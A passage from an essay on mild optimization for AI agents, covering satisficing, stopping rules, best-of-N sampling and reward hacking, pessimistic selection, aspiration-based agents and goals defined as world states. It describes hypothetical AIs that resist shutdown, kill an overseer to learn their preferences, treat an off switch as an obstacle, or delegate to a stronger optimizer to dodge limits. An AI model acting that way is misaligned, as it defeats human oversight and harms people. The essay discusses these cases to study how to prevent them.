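| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 |

A rule of stopping at a fixed value for each type of list correctly described about 86% of decisions to stop or continue for the simpler sums and 78% for the harder ones, compared with 50% for guessing. A fixed time limit fitted poorly because students who found a high value early stopped early.

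This supports Simon's account of how people choose but is less encouraging for mild optimization. The students set higher standards when the sums were easier and when there were more options. An AI that evaluates plans quickly and can think of many might also raise its standards unless its designers fix the threshold. An agent that stops searching early may still maximize among the options it has examined. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011), in *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, tracked people's eye movements as they chose and found them quite good at picking the best of the items they had seen.

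### Charging for time

Instead of fixing a threshold, designers could charge the agent k points for each plan it draws. If u is the best score so far and s is the score of the next plan, another draw is worthwhile when

E[max(s − u, 0)] > k.

For an agent holding plan B, the expected improvement from another draw is 0.15×2 + 0.04×3 + 0.01×5 = 0.47. The agent stops at B if the charge per draw is above 0.47 and continues if it is below. The table gives the best stopping rule for each charge. Net value excludes the charge.

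| Charge per draw | Plans the agent accepts | Average draws | Average score | Average hidden cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1.97 | Any | 1 | 3.97 | 1.23 | 2.74 |
| 0.47 to 1.97 | B, C, D, E | 2 | 5.94 | 2.46 | 3.48 |
| 0.07 to 0.47 | C, D, E | 5 | 7.35 | 6.15 | 1.20 |
| 0.02 to 0.07 | D, E | 20 | 8.4 | 21.6 | −13.2 |
| Below 0.02 | E | 100 | 10 | 100 | −90 |

The cut-offs match those of Gillen's simple rule in the last section. An agent that accepts a fraction q of plans needs 1/q draws on average, so it maximizes the average score minus k/q. This is Gillen's formula with the charge k in place of the score's average error. A charge of 1 per draw makes the agent as cautious as if its designers thought the score was off by 1 on average.

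But the cost of computing can fall without the score becoming more accurate. If the charge reflects the real cost of computing, a fall in that cost from 1 to 0.01 moves the agent from the row with the highest net value to the row with the lowest. A charge for time protects against a bad score only if designers set it according to the score's error and keep it at that level as computers get faster.

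### The regress of search costs

An agent that weighs the gain from searching against the resources it uses is still maximizing a score that includes those resources. To compare the two, someone has to decide how many points a draw or a minute is worth. The calculation also takes time, so a perfect optimizer would have to work out how long to spend on it, then how long to spend working that out, and so on without end. The philosophers Schmidtz and Michalos use regresses of this kind to argue that ideal optimizing is impossible.

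*We Are Optimizers*, a philosophy paper that defends optimizing, replies that satisficers face the same regress, since they need a satisfactory set of options and a satisfactory way of choosing that set. People usually end the regress without deliberating, as when someone puts on flip-flops for the beach. The paper argues that a person who settles for good-enough limits on a decision and then picks the best option within them is still optimizing, in the only way humans can.

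One step in this defence is doubtful. The paper concludes that if a seller could always get an offer 20% higher by waiting, stopping at any point would be equally good, because no offer would be the best. But the tenth offer would still be worth more than the first.

The students' behaviour suggests that people often don't make the calculation. Caplin and colleagues worked out the best stopping value for someone who has to spend mental effort on each option examined. It depends on the amount of effort and the spread of values, but not on the length of the list. The students' stopping values, however, rose with longer lists. In the two-minute version, the best stopping value also falls over time, because later changes are less likely to count. The researchers found no sign that the students' stopping values fell, and suggest that the students used a rule of thumb.

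For an AI, who sets the limit matters more than the regress as a puzzle about rationality. If the agent calculates its own stopping point, its restraint depends on its estimates of what further search would gain and the resources it would use. A limit that designers fix in advance ends the regress but can't adapt to how much is at stake.

### Best-of-N

The most common fixed limit is best-of-N sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of N draws from a base model. No plan becomes more than N times as likely as it is under the base model, because the chance that a plan is among the N draws is at most N times its base probability (see the section on quantilizers).

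The best of N draws scores no higher than D only if none of the draws is E. With N = 10, the probability of this is 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904, so the system picks E 9.6% of the time. The same method gives 30.6% for D, 49.1% for C, 10.6% for B and 0.1% for A.

| N | Chance of E | Average score | Average hidden cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 1% | 3.97 | 1.23 | 2.74 |
| 2 | 2.0% | 5.11 | 2.41 | 2.70 |
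| 10 | 9.6% | 7.37 | 10.7 | −3.3 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.26 | 64.1 | −54.9 |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 10.0 | 100.0 | −90.0 |

In this example, best-of-N does worse than imitation at every N above 1, although a quantilizer with q = 0.5 does better. Best-of-2 chooses E almost as often as that quantilizer, but it also chooses A a quarter of the time. Best-of-N also becomes more extreme every time its budget increases, unlike an agent that stops at the first acceptable plan.

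Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analysed this trade-off for language models. They compared best-of-N with any better policy the designers might hope to match. With true rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most about

C/N + √(N × ε²).

C measures how rare the better policy's answers are under the base model, and ε² is the reward model's average squared error on ordinary answers. The first term falls as N grows, because a good answer is more likely to be among the candidates. The second rises because selection can make rare, inaccurately scored answers up to N times more common.

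With C = 1 and ε = 0.01, the sum is smallest near N = 34, at about 0.09. By N = 10,000, it reaches 1, the whole range of the reward. Huang and colleagues proved that the rising term reflects real failures in the worst case. They also proved that even with the best N, the shortfall can shrink more slowly than under an ideal method, as ε^(2/3) rather than ε. Designers may also be unable to tell at what N performance starts to decline, particularly since that point can differ from one question to the next.

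### Pessimism when choosing an answer

The problem is that N does two jobs. Raising it finds better answers, but it also makes the selection more extreme. Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates these jobs by applying the chi-squared penalty from the last section when the model answers, without retraining it. The method has three steps:

1. Draw N answers, score them and use the scores to set a threshold. A separate parameter controls how cautious the threshold is.
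2. Go through the answers, accepting each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold.
3. Return the first accepted answer, or a fresh draw if none passes.

With a threshold of 3, the method accepts the five plans, A to E, with probabilities 0, 2/7, 4/7, 5/7 and 1. It stops after about five draws on average and picks E 4.8% of the time, even if its budget allows many more draws. Huang and colleagues proved that the method achieves the ideal rate if its designers choose the caution parameter well, and that for any setting, more computing cannot lower its performance below a certain level.

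Their tests used 8,192 answers per question. With Phi-3-Mini as the base model and OASST, a small reward model, best-of-N lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 5.6% compared with answering once, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. Many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison favoured the pessimistic method, because the researchers picked its best caution setting but did not tune N for best-of-N.

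Sriraman and Block (2026) dispute whether so much caution is necessary in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They measure success by win rate, meaning how often a judge prefers the chosen answer to an ordinary one. If the reward model usually ranks pairs of ordinary answers correctly, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal by this measure, and the chi-squared method can be far worse. A large N still leads to reward hacking, so they propose a variant whose performance does not decline as N grows.

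Win rate suits chatbots, where developers often have only comparisons to work with. But it ignores how bad a losing answer is. Plan E would lose to every other plan whether its hidden cost were 20 or 20,000. Sriraman and Block note that a low error rate on pairs does not guarantee a small loss of true reward, which is what matters for plans like E.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) consider the chi-squared method too conservative because it treats all unusual answers alike. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. A large prediction error indicates that an answer is unusual for the reward model, and their method subtracts a penalty for this from the answer's score. The next table gives accuracy at the best N and at N = 512, with Llama-3.2-3B generating the answers and OASST scoring them.

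| Basis for selection | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

Yu and colleagues trained the network only on GSM8K problems, so the other columns show how it does on unfamiliar questions. On those questions, ignoring the reward model worked better than combining the two signals. This may reflect the weakness of OASST as much as the value of familiarity. The method also corrects the score but still picks the answer that maximizes it.

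*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts how cautiously it selects an answer to each question. If many answers score close to the maximum, it behaves like the chi-squared penalty. If top scores are rare, it behaves more like a KL penalty, which favours high-scoring answers more strongly. The method was tested with up to 1,024 answers per question on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and general instructions. As N grew, the true reward from best-of-N eventually fell, and the chi-squared method stopped improving early. *Best-of-Tails* generally reached a higher true reward than the chi-squared method without the later decline seen in best-of-N. It estimates how the top scores are distributed from the sampled answers, and this estimate can be unreliable with fewer than about 50 answers.

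### When to stop sampling

Another approach is to keep best-of-N but stop before it does harm. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat the method as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose both kinds of score follow normal distributions, with right answers scoring higher on average but wrong answers varying more. Right answers tend to win when N is small and wrong ones when it is large. The balance tips at roughly

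N* = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, N* is about 7. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.25, N* is about 3,000. An N that is safe for one question may therefore be far too large for another that looks similar.

Yano and colleagues estimate N* without knowing which answers are right. They fit two normal distributions to the scores, assume that the one with the higher mean belongs to the right answers, and stop sampling if the estimate suggests that more samples would do harm. This could fail on the questions where the reward model prefers wrong answers, because the method would classify those answers as right.

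Developers who stop training early have a similar problem. In the small exact model from the section on quantilizers, stopping near the peak in true reward would have helped, but the proxy score doesn't show where the peak is. To find it, developers need an independent measure of quality, at least on a sample. Early stopping also limits only how far training changes the agent, so a partly trained chess program still plays the move it rates highest.

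### Counting optimization in bits

Picking one of N candidates takes log₂ N bits of information, about 3.3 bits for N = 10. The critics mentioned earlier extend this idea by equating a quantilizer with a perfect optimizer limited to about log₂(1/q) bits of output. They claim the two score about equally well, give or take a constant number of bits. They add that MIRI had already found limits on an AI's output unsatisfactory as a safety measure, so they consider quantilizers a failure.

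Their argument runs in both directions. Let q = 2⁻ⁿ, so that log₂(1/q) = n.

- *The quantilizer keeps up with the optimizer.* There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ strategies that take n bits or fewer to write down. If short strategies make up a reasonable share of the base distribution, the best of them has a probability not far below 2⁻ⁿ. A quantilizer with a slightly smaller q will pick that strategy or one at least as good.
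- *The optimizer keeps up with the quantilizer.* A short program can generate a fixed list of strategies that resembles random draws from the base. One of the first few multiples of 2ⁿ entries will almost certainly be in the top 2⁻ⁿ. Giving its position takes about n bits, so an optimizer with a few bits to spare can select it.

The argument assumes that a strategy describable in n bits has a base probability of about 2⁻ⁿ, and that the agent can act through short descriptions, for instance by typing a program into a computer. These assumptions suit a base distribution of random behaviour. As one reply pointed out, nearly all random motor commands would leave a coffee-making robot twitching on the floor, so q would have to be tiny before the robot did anything useful.

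The same reply considered a base that imitates people steering the robot with a joystick, who succeed in making coffee about half the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.25 would do better, and would be equivalent to a superintelligence that can output only two bits, which serve as a random seed for the imitated human. Two bits would give the superintelligence little influence over someone who is only trying to make coffee. However, the reply noted that the quantilizer and the superintelligence would work differently inside, which could affect how likely each is to exploit flaws in its own hardware.

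The unspecified constant also matters more for safety than for performance. Ten extra bits reduce q by a factor of 1,024 and raise the limit on expected hidden cost by the same factor. In the example with five plans, imitation uses no bits and choosing E every time corresponds to only 6.6 bits. The number of bits measures how selective an agent is, but it is a poor measure of the damage its selection can do.

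### Where else the search can happen

A short search can find an extreme plan if the plan is easy to find. In the two-minute experiment, 53% of students worked mainly from the top of the screen down, and they did worse when the best option was near the bottom. Similarly, if an AI's planning method proposed E 20% of the time, best-of-3 would return E 49% of the time. The limit of N times the base probability would still hold, but the base would no longer be safe.

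Training can change the base in this way. Hsu and colleagues describe methods that fine-tune a model on its own best-of-N answers, so that it produces such answers without extra sampling. If a model learned to reproduce best-of-10 exactly, applying best-of-10 to the new model would be the same as applying best-of-100 to the old one. In the five plans, the chance of E would rise from 9.6% to 63.4%, although neither search used more than ten candidates. Designers who want a lasting limit have to measure it from the original base, not the latest model.

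The agent can also delegate the search. "Ask a stronger optimizer and do what it recommends" counts as one candidate, however many plans the optimizer examines. This resembles the satisficer that builds a maximizer, and a penalty for time can make it more likely. If the penalty covers only the agent's own time, delegating a long search gets a high score with the smallest penalty. Designers would have to penalize the optimizer's work too, which is difficult when the optimizer is an outside service that returns only its answer.

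## Can a goal be a range of acceptable totals?

Satisficing, quantilizing and limits on search all restrain an agent for which a higher score is never worse. A designer can instead set both a lower and an upper limit on the total, so that the agent fails if it gets too much. An agent told to bring home about 20 apples would have no reason to strip the orchard. But an average can fall within the range even when individual results are extreme, so the agent's safety depends largely on how it chooses among acceptable plans.

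### Two limits instead of one

Armstrong had argued that ordinary satisficers tend to become maximizers. In *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* (2017), he described an exception, the "doubly bounded satisficer", which tries to keep its expected utility between a lower and an upper limit. Like the earlier agent with a range of 8 to 11 paperclips, it generally has a reason not to become a maximizer.

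When the agent knows exactly what each policy will produce, it can pick one within the limits. It could get the same result by maximizing a substitute utility function that equals 1 inside the limits and 0 outside. Under uncertainty, the substitute may not work. In Armstrong's example, two numbers are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and the agent then picks one of them as its utility.

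Suppose the limits are just below and just above 1/2. Picking a number at random works, since it averages 1/2. An agent that maximizes the substitute function will usually find that neither number is within the limits, so almost every choice is a tie. Its average therefore depends on how it breaks ties, as with ordinary satisficers. If it breaks them at random, it also averages 1/2, but if it takes the higher number, it averages about 2/3, which exceeds the upper limit.

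If the limits are close to 2/3, the agent has to take the higher number almost every time, because no policy averages more than 2/3. A range near the highest possible average therefore turns the agent back into a maximizer.

Armstrong also considers a mixed policy, which takes the higher number when both exceed 1/2 and otherwise picks at random. Both numbers exceed 1/2 a quarter of the time, and the higher one then averages 5/6. Half the time only one does, and a random pick averages 1/2. In the remaining quarter, a random pick averages 1/4. The expected utility is

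¼ × 5/6 + ½ × ½ + ¼ × ¼ = 25/48,

or about 0.52. (*Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* gives 19/48, because it uses 1/3 where the average should be 5/6.) An agent with limits around 25/48 could follow this policy, and Armstrong sees no natural utility function that the policy maximizes.

An ordinary maximizer never loses by receiving free information, but a doubly bounded satisficer that can't modify itself may prefer not to have it. For example, an agent that needs to average 1/2 but always takes the higher of the numbers it sees does better by not looking. The problem gets worse if the acceptable values have a gap. If the agent accepts expected utilities near 0.2 or near 0.8 but nothing in between, tossing a coin to choose between a policy at 0.2 and one at 0.8 gives 0.5, which is unacceptable. Armstrong presents the agent as a curiosity, not a useful design.

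### Aspiration sets

SatisfIA, a research project led by the mathematician Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, has tried to build useful agents from a similar idea. It gives the example of a powerful AI that manages the climate. The AI would have to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without decreasing global GDP, rather than maximize a complicated function of temperature and GDP.

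The main technical paper is *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024). Its agent has one or more evaluation metrics, which are quantities relevant to its task, such as the number of apples in the house or the money spent. A higher value is not necessarily better. Each action may change the metrics, and the changes to each metric add up to a total by the end of the task.

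The designers give the agent an aspiration set, which contains all the expected totals they would accept. For an order of ten pieces of fruit at no more than €1 each, the set consists of every combination with

apples + oranges = 10 and cost ≤ 10,

where neither kind of fruit can be negative. The designers build any trade-offs between metrics into the shape of the set, so the agent never has to combine apples, oranges and euros into one measure of success. The set must be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. This excludes gaps like the one in Armstrong's example.

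A metric can also record whether an event happens. The designers could then require at least a 95% chance of finishing the job and at most a 1% chance of damaging something. The broomstick from the first section could stop at a 96% chance of a full cauldron, but it could also keep pouring if it caused no damage. An upper limit of 98% would force it to stop, but it would then have to leave the cauldron unfilled at least 2% of the time. Two-sided ranges suit quantities like temperature better than probabilities of success.

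### Passing an aspiration from step to step

Most tasks take many steps, and the agent has to stay on course for an acceptable total throughout. To do this, it first works out its feasible sets, the sets of expected totals it could still reach from each state and after each action. With a single metric, each feasible set is an interval from the lowest reachable expected total to the highest.

*Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* (2024), an essay from the same project, describes the simplest version, in which the agent has one metric and has to hit an exact expected total. The agent repeats five steps:

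1. Give each action an aspiration as close to the current target as that action's feasible interval allows.
2. Choose one action with an aspiration at or below the target and another with an aspiration at or above it.
3. Pick one of the two at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the target.
4. Carry out the action and observe the new state.
5. Find where the action's aspiration lay within its interval, and make the same relative position in the new state's interval the next target.

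Suppose the target is 4. The agent freely chooses an action that can yield 6 to 10, and then needs a counteracting action, which can yield 0 to 3. The closest it can get to 4 is 6 with the first action and 3 with the second. It therefore takes the first with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3, since

⅓ × 6 + ⅔ × 3 = 4.

The last step matters when the result of an action is uncertain. In the essay's example, a household robot wants an expected 2.5 apples from a market where it can buy one or two packs of three. If it takes public transport, it gets there in time with probability 2/3 and otherwise comes home with nothing, so the feasible interval for this option is 2 to 4. The target of 2.5 is a quarter of the way up that interval. If the robot reaches the market, it therefore aims a quarter of the way up from 3 to 6, which is 3.75, and buys a second pack with probability 1/4.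 Its expected total is ⅔ × 3.75 = 2.5.

This works because an action's feasible interval is an average of the intervals of the states it might lead to, weighted by probability and adjusted for any immediate change. Keeping the same relative position in each state therefore preserves the target on average.

The robot could also walk to the market and buy one pack with probability 5/6, and otherwise stay at home. This too gives an average of 2.5 apples, but the robot deliberately gets nothing one time in six to make up for the extra half an apple the other times. That may be acceptable for a weekly errand, where surpluses and shortages even out, but it would be strange for a job that the robot does only once.

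### More than one metric

With several metrics, feasible sets can have complicated shapes. Dima and colleagues approximate them using one more reference policy than there are metrics. The expected totals of these policies are the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for two metrics and a tetrahedron for three. The agent can reach any point inside the simplex by mixing the reference policies.

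At each step, the agent chooses one action freely, plus one action in the direction of each corner to counteract the free action if necessary. For each chosen action, it shifts the aspiration set to fit into that action's simplex, shrinking the set if there isn't enough room. It then solves a linear program to find the probabilities that make the free action as likely as possible while keeping the average within the original set.

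A range gives the agent more freedom than an exact target. If it may aim anywhere between 3.5 and 4.5 in the earlier example, it can aim for 6 to 7 with the first action and 2 to 3 with the second. Taking the first action with probability 3/8 then keeps the average between 3.5 and 4.5. The agent could also shrink the two actions' ranges to the single points 6 and 3 and take the first action with probability 1/2. Shrinking the ranges gives the agent more freedom in choosing the current action but leaves less for later ones. Dima and colleagues suggest a schedule that uses up this freedom evenly over the task.

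Shrinking the range can also change what kind of agent an agent is. An agent whose initial range has no effective upper limit is a satisficer. As the range shrinks, its upper end may fall below the highest total the agent could still reach, which gives the agent an effective upper limit. The agent may therefore become less like a maximizer over time, unlike Armstrong's satisficer, which had a reason to become one.

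### The guarantee and its price

Dima and colleagues proved that the expected totals fall within the aspiration set if the set overlaps the feasible set at the start. The agent must also have a correct model of its environment, including the probability that each action leads to each state. The environment must have a finite number of states and be acyclic, meaning that the agent can never return to an earlier state. Including the time in each state's description makes the environment acyclic.

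Preparing for a task takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions, meaning combinations of a state, an action and a next state. After that, the time for each step grows in proportion to the number of actions and polynomially with the number of metrics, but doesn't depend on the number of states.

The method must also find suitable reference policies. Dima and colleagues have not proved how long this takes, but they conjecture that the average number of attempts grows in proportion to the number of metrics, d. In their simulations, with 1,000 random environments for each d from 1 to 8, the average was always below 2d + 1. An earlier learning method for convex goals may need a number of training rounds proportional to 1/ε² to get within distance ε of the set.

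These are good results for planning with a known model, but a realistic environment can have too many states to list. The guarantee also covers only expected totals. The actual total may be far outside the range every time, as long as the totals above and below the range average out to a value within it.

### Hitting the average with extreme plans

*Aspiration-based designs 2* illustrates this with an agent that chooses at random, at the start of the task, whether to minimize or maximize the metric throughout. With the right probabilities, the agent can hit any feasible target on average. If told to restore the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level, it might randomize between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect, so that the expected temperature is exactly the target.

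The next table shows several ways to get an average proxy score of 5 using the five plans from the first section, and includes the quantilizer for comparison.

| How the agent averages 5 | Chance of E | Average hidden cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 0% | 0 | 5 |
| A 40%, C 60% | 0% | 0.6 | 4.4 |
| A 50%, D 50% | 0% | 1 | 4 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.66 | 1.5% | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| A 62.5%, E 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.5 | −32.5 |

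Every row meets the aspiration exactly. The best row is better than anything a quantilizer can achieve with these plans, and the worst row is a disaster. The upper limit prevents the agent from choosing E every time, but still allows E about 25 times as often as the quantilizer does. If the target is above 8, the agent must sometimes choose E, because the other plans score at most 8.

The step-by-step algorithm is meant to avoid extremes but does not always succeed. In the example with a target of 4, the agent aims for 6 after choosing the first action. This is the lowest total it can still reach, so it has to minimize the metric for the rest of the task. After choosing the counteracting action, it aims for 3, the highest total it can still reach, so it has to maximize the metric. The essay acknowledges that this happens whenever an agent carries out an action whose interval does not contain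 its target. An agent aiming for a range can stay slightly away from the ends, as in the version with limits of 3.5 and 4.5.

Step 1 could instead keep the target's relative position within each action's interval, which would avoid the ends more often but would make the total less predictable. Suppose an agent can buy zero or one apple on each of two days and wants one in total. It always gets exactly one under the original rule, but under the alternative it tosses a coin each day and gets zero, one or two with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

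The agent also uses maximization in its calculations. With one metric, it finds its feasible intervals by computing the policies that minimize and maximize the total. With several metrics, it finds each reference policy by choosing actions whose expected totals point as closely as possible in a certain direction. To do this, it multiplies each metric by a weight and adds the results, but the weights change from one search to the next and do not measure how good an outcome is. The agent uses these policies to learn what is possible, and normally follows a mixture of less extreme actions.

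It is reasonable to distinguish calculating an extreme policy from carrying it out, but the distinction weakens when the aspiration lies at the end of an interval, because the agent then has to minimize or maximize. If designers used more moderate reference policies, the agent could reach only a smaller range of totals, but it would not have to minimize or maximize even at the ends of that range.

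### Choosing among acceptable plans

Many plans meet an aspiration, so the agent can choose among them by other criteria, such as how little the total varies. In the table, this criterion would favor always taking B over mixing A and E, whose scores are far apart. But it helps only because the harmful plan has an unusual score. If another plan also scored 5 but had a hidden harm of 100, the agent could not tell it from B.

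Dima and colleagues suggest several criteria that concern safety more directly. One is to stay close to a default policy learned from people, as measured by KL divergence. Another is disordering potential, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried to, or if it malfunctioned. For a state s, it is

H(s) = ln Σ exp(H(s, a)),

with the sum taken over the available actions a. H(s, a) is the expected value of −ln p(s′ | s, a) + H(s′), where s′ is the next state, and H is zero at the end of the task. The first term accounts for the randomness of the next step, and the second for the disorder the agent could still cause afterwards.

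An agent with only one possible action, which has a certain result and ends the task, has a disordering potential of ln 1 = 0. In a control room with 100 switches, each leading to a different certain result, the disordering potential is ln 100, or about 4.6. An agent that prefers low values would tend to stay out of the control room even if it had no plan to touch the switches. This preference is loosely related to avoiding power, but disordering potential measures unpredictability, not harm. A room with one switch that reliably destroys a city has a disordering potential of ln 2, or about 0.7, since the agent can either press the switch or leave it alone.

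Criteria that look only one step ahead can spread work unevenly. Suppose an agent has five days to complete 10 units of work, and can do or undo up to 4 units a day. If it prefers to do as little as possible each day, it will do 0, 0, 2, 4 and 4 units, working at full capacity for the last two days. If it prefers to keep the remaining work near the middle of what it could still do or undo, it will do 4, 4, 2, 0 and 0. Neither rule produces a steady 2 units a day. Disordering potential avoids this weakness by taking later steps into account, but requires more calculation.

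Safety criteria are also proxies, so an agent that minimized them completely could exploit their flaws. Dima and colleagues therefore recommend a soft preference, with the probability of each candidate action proportional to

exp(−β × Σ αⱼ gⱼ(a)),

where gⱼ(a) is how badly action a does on criterion j, and αⱼ is the weight of that criterion. This is a soft-optimal policy with a uniform base distribution. It brings back the problems of choosing β and of giving the scores a common unit. The agent doesn't combine its evaluation metrics into one number, but it does combine its safety criteria.

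Changing a metric's units, such as giving a temperature range in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius, would not affect most of the method. It would affect the search for reference policies, which depends on angles between totals, and some safety criteria, such as the variance of the total.

### Learning to hit a target

The planning algorithm assumes a known environment. During an internship supervised by Heitzig, Dumas (2023) tested agents that have to learn their environment, in *Satisficing Reinforcement learning*. At every step, the first design aimed for a value a fixed fraction λ of the way from the lowest action value to the highest. It is an ordinary maximizer when λ = 1 and a minimizer when λ = 0.

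The fraction λ is a poor guide to the final result. In one small environment, the agent's expected total is 20λ², so λ = 0.5 yields 5, a quarter of the maximum. Setting λ below 1 guarantees that the agent does not maximize exactly, but the agent may still come close enough to exploit flaws in the reward.

Dumas then gave agents an overall target. The obvious method, subtracting each reward from the target and aiming for what remains, can overshoot. In one example with a target of 10, the agent ends up with either 15 or 10, each with probability 1/2. It cannot give back the extra 5, so it averages 12.5. Keeping the target's relative position, as in the planning algorithm, solves this in theory.

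In practice, the agents often missed their targets. The experiments used a repeated bandit, a small boat-racing game and an empty room with an exit, averaging results over ten training runs. *Aspiration-based Q-learning* (2023), a shorter account of the same work, reports that agents in the bandit task began each episode by choosing the most rewarding arms and overshot their targets. Later in training, they learned to avoid rewards towards the end of each episode to bring the total back down. They eventually got close to the right average by overshooting and then overcorrecting.

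Simple subtraction was more stable than keeping the relative position, the theoretically better method. A later version trained separate estimates for the upper and lower limits. After a million training steps, keeping the relative position worked about as well as subtraction in the bandit and boat-racing tasks, but the agents still did poorly in the empty room.

Dumas thinks the main difficulty is that these agents need accurate estimates of how much each action will yield. Maximizing requires less accuracy, because an ordinary Q-learning agent only has to rank the best action first, which it can do even if all its estimates are too low. An agent aiming for a particular total will miss it if its estimates are wrong, even if it ranks every action correctly.

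The experiments measured whether the agents hit their targets, not whether the targets prevented harm. Dima and colleagues report that preliminary tests with learned reference policies suggest the approach can work for a single metric. They have not yet extended those tests to several metrics.

Some later research on learning with aspirations uses only a lower limit. *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* (2025) builds on the rule that Shinriki and colleagues analysed, and agents that follow that rule have no incentive to avoid exceeding their target.

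Heitzig's research has also moved towards a form of maximization. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes an AI that estimates how likely each person would be to achieve each of many possible goals. The AI turns these estimates into a measure of each person's power, combines the measures across people and over time, and softly maximizes the result. The aim is to make the objective itself safer, but this approach requires the single overall score that aspiration sets were meant to avoid.

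## Is a goal easier to bound when it is a state of the world?

An aspiration set limits totals that build up during a task, such as apples or euros. A designer can instead define the goal as a region containing every world state that counts as success. For the pink car, the region contains every state with at least one pink car. This goal doesn't limit what the agent does to get into the region or stay there, although it seems bounded because a state is either in the region or outside it, and a second car adds nothing.

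### States, histories and running totals

Suppose the goal is for the car to be pink at 5 pm. Nothing that happens after 5 pm can make the agent more successful. If the agent instead earns a point for every minute that the car is pink, its score has no natural limit, and it gains from preserving the car for centuries. A goal can also cover the whole history of states, such as requiring that the car be pink at 5 pm and that the agent not have stolen the paint.

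A goal about the final state does not depend on how the agent reaches it. *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, an essay about AIs that accept correction and shutdown, illustrates the danger with an AI that prefers whatever future states its overseer would prefer. This AI might resist shutdown, kill the overseer and take apart their brain to learn those preferences, then bring about the preferred states. A goal about histories could rule out every history in which the agent disobeys an order to stop.

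But histories are so detailed that any behaviour at all fits some goal defined over them. If every history the agent might produce has a utility of 1 and the rest have 0, the agent maximizes expected utility whatever it does. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) examines this objection, raised earlier by the AI researcher Rohin Shah, and finds it broadly correct. A mild agent therefore has a utility function over histories too, but knowing this doesn't help anyone build a mild agent.

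Whether a goal is about states or histories also depends on what a state includes. In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) handle rewards that depend on the previous state and action by adding both to the description of the current state. Adding a complete record of the past would turn any goal about histories into a goal about states.

### Optimization without a utility function

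*The ground of optimization*, an essay by Alex Flint, defines optimization through target states alone. An optimizing system tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set of states, called the basin of attraction, and does so despite disturbances along the way. The system includes the agent, if there is one, and whatever the agent is changing.

A ball in a valley qualifies, because it rolls to the bottom even if someone pushes it on the way. So does a team of builders who replace the walls that a vandal removes at night. A satellite does not, because a nudge puts it into a new orbit and nothing brings it back.

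Flint's simplest example is a program that calculates the square root of 2. It starts with an estimate x and repeatedly subtracts 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2). From 1, the next estimate is 1.004. If someone changes the estimate to 3 while the program is running, the next one is 2.916, and the program still converges to 1.414. The basin, meaning the set of estimates that lead to the square root of 2, is smaller than Flint says. Flint includes every number the computer can store, but an estimate of −1 leads to −1.414, and estimates starting from 100 diverge.

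The reference page *Defining optimization* notes that any outcome can be called the target after the fact. Flint's definition makes this harder, because the system has to reach the same small target from many starting points. It still counts very simple systems like the ball as optimizing systems, so being one is not in itself a sign of danger.

### What would mildness mean here?

Flint's definition of an optimizing system suggests some ways to weaken one, though Flint does not define mildness. Designers could widen the target, shrink the basin or reduce the system's resistance to disturbance.

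A wide target is easier to hit, but it may contain extreme states. The target "at least one pink car" includes states in which every car on Earth is pink. Adding "and everything else unchanged" removes those states and makes the target much smaller. In a world of one car and nine other objects, each of which can have ten colours, one state in ten has a pink car, but only one in ten billion also has a particular colour for each of the other objects. An agent can still hit the smaller target by painting the car and leaving everything else alone, so the size of a target is a poor measure of how much optimization it requires. An older definition by Yudkowsky, which Flint discusses, works better here because it measures how unlikely the result would have been without the agent, and objects mostly keep their colours by themselves.

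An agent with a small basin succeeds only from a few starting situations. A painting robot might work only when the car is in the garage and the paint is on the shelf, so it could not go looking for more cars or paint. The small basin doesn't limit what the robot does in the garage, though.

Resistance to disturbance seems closest to what people mean by mildness. Flint compares the ball in the valley with the same ball plus a robot whose goal is to get it to the bottom. A barrier stops the ball on its own, but the robot lifts it over. Flint treats this as a difference of degree, in which adding the robot makes the system a stronger optimizer. A robot that overcomes every obstacle is dangerous, because an owner reaching for the off switch is also an obstacle, but one that overcomes none would give up when it rains. Designers want a painting robot that copes with rain and obeys its owner, and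 Flint's framework can express this because a system may be robust to some disturbances and not others. But the framework only describes this behaviour and doesn't provide a rule for choosing actions that would produce it.

### Reaching a state and keeping it

An agent that only has to reach a state can often afford to be weak. If each attempt to paint the car works with probability 0.01, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is

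1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

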